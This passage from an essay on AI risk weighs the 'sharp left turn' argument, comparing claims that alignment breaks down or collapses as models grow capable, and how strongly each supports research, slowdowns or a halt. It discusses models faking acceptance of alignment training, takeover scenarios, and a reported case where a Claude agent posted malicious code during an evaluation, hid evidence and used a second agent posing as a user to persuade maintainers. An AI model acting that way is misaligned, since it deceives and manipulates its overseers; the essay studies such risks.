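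*Does the Friendliness of Current LLMs Depend on Poor Generalization?*, a draft whose author found current models friendlier than expected, raises the possibility that they behave well partly because they generalize poorly. Large language models (LLMs) often need long training to acquire each skill reliably. A model that thought more deeply and coherently about itself might respond differently to the same alignment training, for instance by pretending to accept it. If so, the good record of current models would depend on a weakness that developers are trying to remove. The draft also gives a reason for optimism, since a model that generalizes better should be better at acting appropriately in new situations.

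The author proposes a test in which researchers would take models that generalize to different degrees, for example because some have had extra training in code or step-by-step reasoning, give them all the same alignment training, and compare the results. The author thinks much of this work would be difficult for people outside the leading companies, because the companies keep their training methods secret.

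### Telling breakdown from collapse

The evidence supports the breakdown claim best, since humans arguably can no longer supervise models reliably and monitoring them is becoming harder. It supports the lag claim in particular experiments, such as CoinRun, but not yet as a general rule about large models. The collapse claim remains untested. No published result shows alignment failing broadly because a model became more capable, and the improvements so far come from models below the capability level at which Soares expects the failure.

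To distinguish breakdown from collapse, researchers would need a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last. They could produce ten kinds of good behavior by ten different methods, leave those methods unchanged, and record the step at which each one failed. Scattered failures would indicate separate breakdowns. If the failures were independent and equally likely to come at any of 20 steps, the chance of eight or more coming at the same step would be about 1 in 30 million. Such a cluster would point to a common cause, which the collapse claim requires. The researchers would then have to test whether developers could repair the damage before the next model arrived.

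If failures clustered in weak models, that would be strong evidence that the failures share a cause, and people would survive to study them. Scattered failures would be less conclusive, because some flaws may stay hidden until a model can take over. Such a result would be more reassuring if the tested models had believed that a takeover would succeed, and if researchers could establish that belief without relying on the models' own reports.

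## How strong a reading each practical conclusion needs

People have to decide what to do about AI long before any experiment can distinguish a breakdown from a collapse. People who take the sharp left turn seriously have drawn several practical conclusions, and some assume more about alignment than others. Someone who defends a conclusion with a strong claim when a weak claim would support it has exaggerated but not equivocated.

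| Conclusion | Weakest claim about alignment that supports it | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment deserves more research | A modest chance of a harmful lag or breakdown | Research that lowers the risk at an acceptable cost |
| Most research plans miss the hard part | The breakdown claim, for most current methods and for a shared reason | An accurate account of what the plans assume |
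| AI development should slow down or stop | A modest chance of a breakdown that people fail to repair | A slowdown that lowers the risk at an acceptable cost |
| Nothing except a halt is worth pursuing | Near-certainty that people will fail to align a superintelligence in time | A halt that governments can enforce |
| If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies | Near-certainty that people will fail to align a superintelligence in time | An AI that takes over and leaves no survivors |

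None of these conclusions requires alignment to fail abruptly, since a slow failure that nobody repaired could be just as fatal. The collapse claim would make the last two easier to defend, because an abrupt failure would leave less time for repairs, but they require near-certainty either way.

### More research

The call for more research assumes the least, and even people who are fairly happy with today's models make it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". If forced to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what a typical human would, but he is still very worried about future systems.

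Bentham's Bulldog, the philosophy blogger whose review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* drew a long reply from Harms, puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at only 2.6 percent. He still considers this an insane risk to run, and encourages his readers to take jobs in alignment.

A simple formula shows why such small probabilities can be enough:

value of a precaution = (risk before − risk after) × what is at stake

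If research halves a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, it removes five percentage points, so it is worth doing as long as what we give up for it is worth less than 5 percent of what the catastrophe would destroy. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive today, the research would prevent 400 million expected deaths. Halving a 2.6 percent risk would still prevent about 100 million.

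The value of alignment research depends on how much it reduces the risk, not on how high the risk is to begin with. Someone who thinks research could lower the risk from 99 percent to 98 should value it a fifth as much as someone who thinks it could lower the risk from 10 percent to 5. A stronger reading of the sharp left turn can therefore weaken the case for research, if it implies that research will hardly help. Some research might even do harm. Soares complains that, at worst, newcomers to the field end up improving capabilities through work that is only superficially about alignment.

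### Plans that miss the hard part

In the follow-up to his post on the sharp left turn, Soares draws a more demanding conclusion, that most alignment research doesn't address the hard part of the problem. He goes through about a dozen proposals, mostly as imaginary conversations with the researchers behind them, and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of them.

One proposal is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were planning to deceive anyone. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamond, which is carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. Truthfulness is much harder to define, because it depends on what the operators believe and on which ways of explaining an alien concept count as manipulation. In his view, a plan that starts from a truthful AI assumes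 that someone has already solved the hard part.

Another proposal is to train a second system to report what the first one knows, including any thoughts of deception, so that further training can remove them. Soares objects that the AI may gain many of its abilities outside training, so further training may not easily correct it. It may also invent concepts that the second system can't interpret. He compares this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. Researchers who had decoded the visual cortex would still be unable to interpret human thoughts about topology. A second system that could keep up with the AI would also be highly capable, so it would need to be aligned too.

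Soares has a more favorable view of John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Wentworth suspects that concepts have a common format, which people could learn to recognize inside an AI and perhaps use to choose its goal. Soares doubts this, but he considers the work a real attempt at the hard part. He also supports research on reading the internal workings of AI systems, though he thinks its current aims are too modest.

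Soares's objections to the first two plans depend on different claims. If training for truthfulness would stop working in a more capable system, it is a poor foundation whether it fails in a day or over ten years, so that objection needs only the breakdown claim. His objection to the second system depends more on speed. If an AI's concepts changed only slightly from one model to the next, developers might be able to retrain the second system to follow them. Soares says the plan assumes capabilities come mostly from "the slow grind of gradient descent". To dismiss the plan, he needs something close to the collapse claim.

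The claim that most plans miss the hard part also requires that a hard part exists, meaning a weakness that most current methods share. The claim that more people should look for a remedy requires much less. Someone who gives Soares's picture a 20 percent chance of being right could still object if the field devoted only 2 percent of its effort to finding a remedy.

Soares argues partly in this way. He compares alignment research to a field full of contingency plans where nobody is working on Plan A, and he predicts "death by problem not assailed" rather than by a problem too hard to solve. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely independent approaches to the hard part, he would start to think the odds were favorable. He still considers a solution to this problem necessary but not sufficient.

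### Slowing down

In 2022, Soares thought that good enough global coordination could save humanity but that the world was nowhere near it. He suggested that people who disagreed should practice on pandemic preparedness. By 2025, he and Yudkowsky were calling for an international halt. Their book supports this call by claiming that everyone will otherwise die, but MIRI has also defended it with a weaker claim. *The Problem* argues that a rapid policy response is justified if companies are building technology that is "likely to cause human extinction". Some people who don't think extinction is nearly certain have also called for a slowdown.

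One of them is Christiano, who in 2022 accused Yudkowsky of confusing having only one critical try with being unable to learn beforehand. In November 2026, he gave the Hinton Lectures, which Geoffrey Hinton hosts each year in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening statement that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that anyone would be as powerless to stop them as a single person would be to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the actual risk is lower because governments will intervene.

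A week later, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

Christiano's reasons resemble the breakdown claim. Training rewards AI systems for scoring well, not for helping people, and they are learning to exploit this. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes one of his examples, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code during a safety evaluation. When human maintainers got in its way, it hid the evidence and used a second agent, posing as an ordinary user, to help persuade them that its request was reasonable. Christiano thinks that fixing such cheating and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. According to Patel, Christiano gives no single current approach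 better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Christiano thinks progress could become extremely fast, with about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He expects that developers would quite likely lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion. His estimate therefore doesn't support relying on gradual progress. But it doesn't require all alignment methods to fail at one transition, since developers could also lose control if methods failed one after another faster than they could replace them. He also didn't reach this estimate by adopting a new theory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same picture in 2016.

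Christiano argues for slowing down mostly to keep options open. He thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and that developers may want to stop partway but be unable to. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano wants developers to slow down now, until they have the means to slow down later. In practice this would mean "not training GPT-7" rather than giving up AI.

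Weak security is part of the problem, because if a company paused for safety after a rival had stolen its methods, the rival could race ahead. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano thinks better security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. This argument requires only a serious chance that people will need to stop but won't be able to.

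Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, also takes a milder view of the problem but calls for restraint. In an August 2026 debate that gustaf (2026) posted as *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said that current human institutions cannot align a superintelligence, and Irving signaled strong disagreement. Yet Irving told Tom Reed that governments should slow the race now, and suggested that an agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough.

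Large disagreements about speed also matter less than one might expect. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50 percent, and Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 percent. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they agreed that society needs a sensible plan in either case.

A slowdown could also backfire, for instance by giving less careful developers time to catch up. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of cutting a 10 percent risk to 5 percent and a 40 percent chance of raising it to 12 percent. On average the risk falls by 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2 percentage points, so the slowdown is worth giving up as much as 2.2 percent of what is at stake. If the bad outcome raised the risk to 20 percent, the average risk would go up by one point, and the slowdown would be a mistake even if it required no sacrifice. Disputes about slowing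 down can therefore depend more on what governments and rival companies would do than on how alignment fails.

### Whether a ten percent risk is a retreat

This difference between what the book claims and what a slowdown requires led to a dispute between MacAskill and Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI. In a short review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill wrote that its arguments disappointed him. He thought its proposed ban was extremely unlikely to happen, could do harm, and distracted from more practical measures.

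Bensinger replied that MacAskill's hopes seemed to depend on about five contested claims, including that alignment is fairly easy, that researchers will have enough time, and that even the least cautious companies will behave responsibly. He thought it would be hard to be more than 90 percent confident in all of them, which leaves a double-digit chance that the race ends in ruin. He wrote that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

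MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He said that he had not asked governments to sit back and that he wanted the option of slowing AI down. He described a view on which the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, perhaps between 1 and 40 percent, and the right response is to try everything that helps. He also said that the book does not argue for the 10 percent chance of ruin and that he had not been arguing against it.

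He is right about the book. A 10 percent risk may be enough reason to condemn the race, but it does not support the claim that everyone will die. Collier had similarly said she would have accepted a title about an unacceptably high chance of death. If Bensinger had defended the title with the lower figure, he would have been retreating to a safer claim.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has explained that a modest claim is not always a retreat, because the view that is easy to defend is sometimes also the one that matters. He was defending effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. Critics said that its supporters really believe in utilitarianism and, when challenged, fall back on the truism that people have strong reasons to do more good. Chappell replied that he wants people to accept the truism itself, since most of them don't act on it. He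 suggests asking whether someone accused of a motte-and-bailey would be satisfied if you agreed with the modest claim, and whether they need the bold claim to support what they recommend.

Bensinger does well on the first question. In a conversation with Shlegeris, he listed several points on which he hoped MacAskill agreed, including that a slowdown would be good in principle and that governments should monitor computing power. He said agreement on these points mattered overwhelmingly more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or much higher. He also does well on the second question, as long as the recommendation is to stop racing. He was trying to show that what he took to be MacAskill's own beliefs should lead MacAskill to the same policy.

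He also kept the bold claim. In the same reply, he compared the benefit of slower progress to that of driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one, and argued that people working with weak AI systems would make almost no progress on alignment. The argument from double-digit risk is thus separate and supports a weaker conclusion.

Bensinger's argument still has a gap, because a one-in-ten chance of a crash rules out a flight only if the alternatives are safer. He acknowledges this when he imagines the plane as the only one leaving a war zone, and says the passengers should then be loud about their situation and desperate for a better option. MacAskill is unsure whether slowing AI down today would help. He leans slightly towards thinking faster progress now would be better, partly because society would wake up to the danger sooner.

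The answer to Chappell's second question changes if the recommendation is to pursue only a halt. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that current research, help from near-human AI and any extra time gained will all be insufficient. A 10 percent risk doesn't justify that confidence. But it isn't clear that MIRI recommends pursuing only a halt. Harms, who does alignment research at MIRI, says that Yudkowsky and Soares want people to take every opportunity to reduce the risk, though they consider some existing work wasteful or dangerous.

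Shlegeris thought that the weaker claims mattered most for decisions, but that the book emphasized a much stronger one and failed to justify it. It was reasonable for reviewers to respond to the claim the book emphasized. The emphasis may also do practical harm. MacAskill described trying to persuade someone who took the risk seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The attempt failed because the potential donor equated AI safety with stopping AI, which they considered foolish.

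### If anyone builds it

The book's title is true only if a superintelligence built with current methods would end up with goals its developers didn't intend, people would fail to correct it in time, it would take over, and the takeover would leave no survivors. A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in one, but he would also consider it a disaster if everyone survived and humanity lost control of its future.

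If each of these four premises has a probability of 0.9, given the ones before it, the probability that all of them are true is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

If each premise has a 99 percent probability, the result is 96 percent. A 66 percent chance of extinction would justify drastic precautions, but it is well short of near-certainty.

Yudkowsky distrusts calculations like this and calls the usual mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". Harms quotes his list of three ways people commit it. They don't adjust their later estimates enough for the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to give every stage a middling probability, which can make any outcome look unlikely if it is divided into enough stages.

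Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog makes all three mistakes. The blogger reached 2.6 percent by multiplying five probabilities:

- 90 percent that people build superintelligent agents
- 30 percent that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned
- 30 percent that more sophisticated methods fail as well
- 40 percent that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss
- 80 percent that the AI is able to defeat humanity

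If ordinary training fails, that is some evidence that alignment is hard, so more sophisticated methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the third and fourth probabilities to 60 percent to account for this would triple the total to about 8 percent. Harms also points to other routes to disaster, such as a single rogue system among many aligned ones, or people gradually losing influence to AI.

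Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy and denied committing it, since he had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities of all the steps an argument needs. Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but shows that it can exaggerate a danger as easily as understate it. A casual guess that humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year implies a 63 percent chance of extinction within a century.

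Bensinger's case against MacAskill also relied on a list. To be 90 percent confident in five claims together, a person must be about 98 percent confident in each, given the others. Bensinger knew this kind of argument can mislead, and said his point was that these five claims looked shaky as a group, not that any five claims would.

Yudkowsky's objection has less force against the four-premise calculation. The probabilities there are already conditional, although whoever supplies them may not have thought hard enough about the conditions. Other routes to extinction would raise the total, but to lift it from 0.66 to 0.96 they would have to lead to extinction in nearly nine-tenths of the cases where the main route does not. The main disagreement is over his remaining complaint, about middling probabilities. Yudkowsky could say that 0.9 is a falsely modest guess and that the evidence supports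 0.99. The calculation can't refute this, but it shows that he needs evidence that strong for all four premises.

Harms thinks critics who focus on such figures have misread the book. He says its thesis is that everyone will die, not that readers should be more than 90 percent sure of it. But people who hear "everyone dies" without qualification will reasonably take it as a confident forecast.

Harms also writes that a non-expert who finishes Yudkowsky and Soares's short introductory book as pessimistic as they are has probably made a mistake. He explains that their pessimism came from searching for solutions for many years and finding none. Readers can't easily check how thorough that search was. The call to stop depends less on it. Harms treats that call as separate from the thesis in the book's title, and someone who put the risk at 10 percent could accept it if they expected a halt to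 reduce the risk enough to outweigh its downsides.
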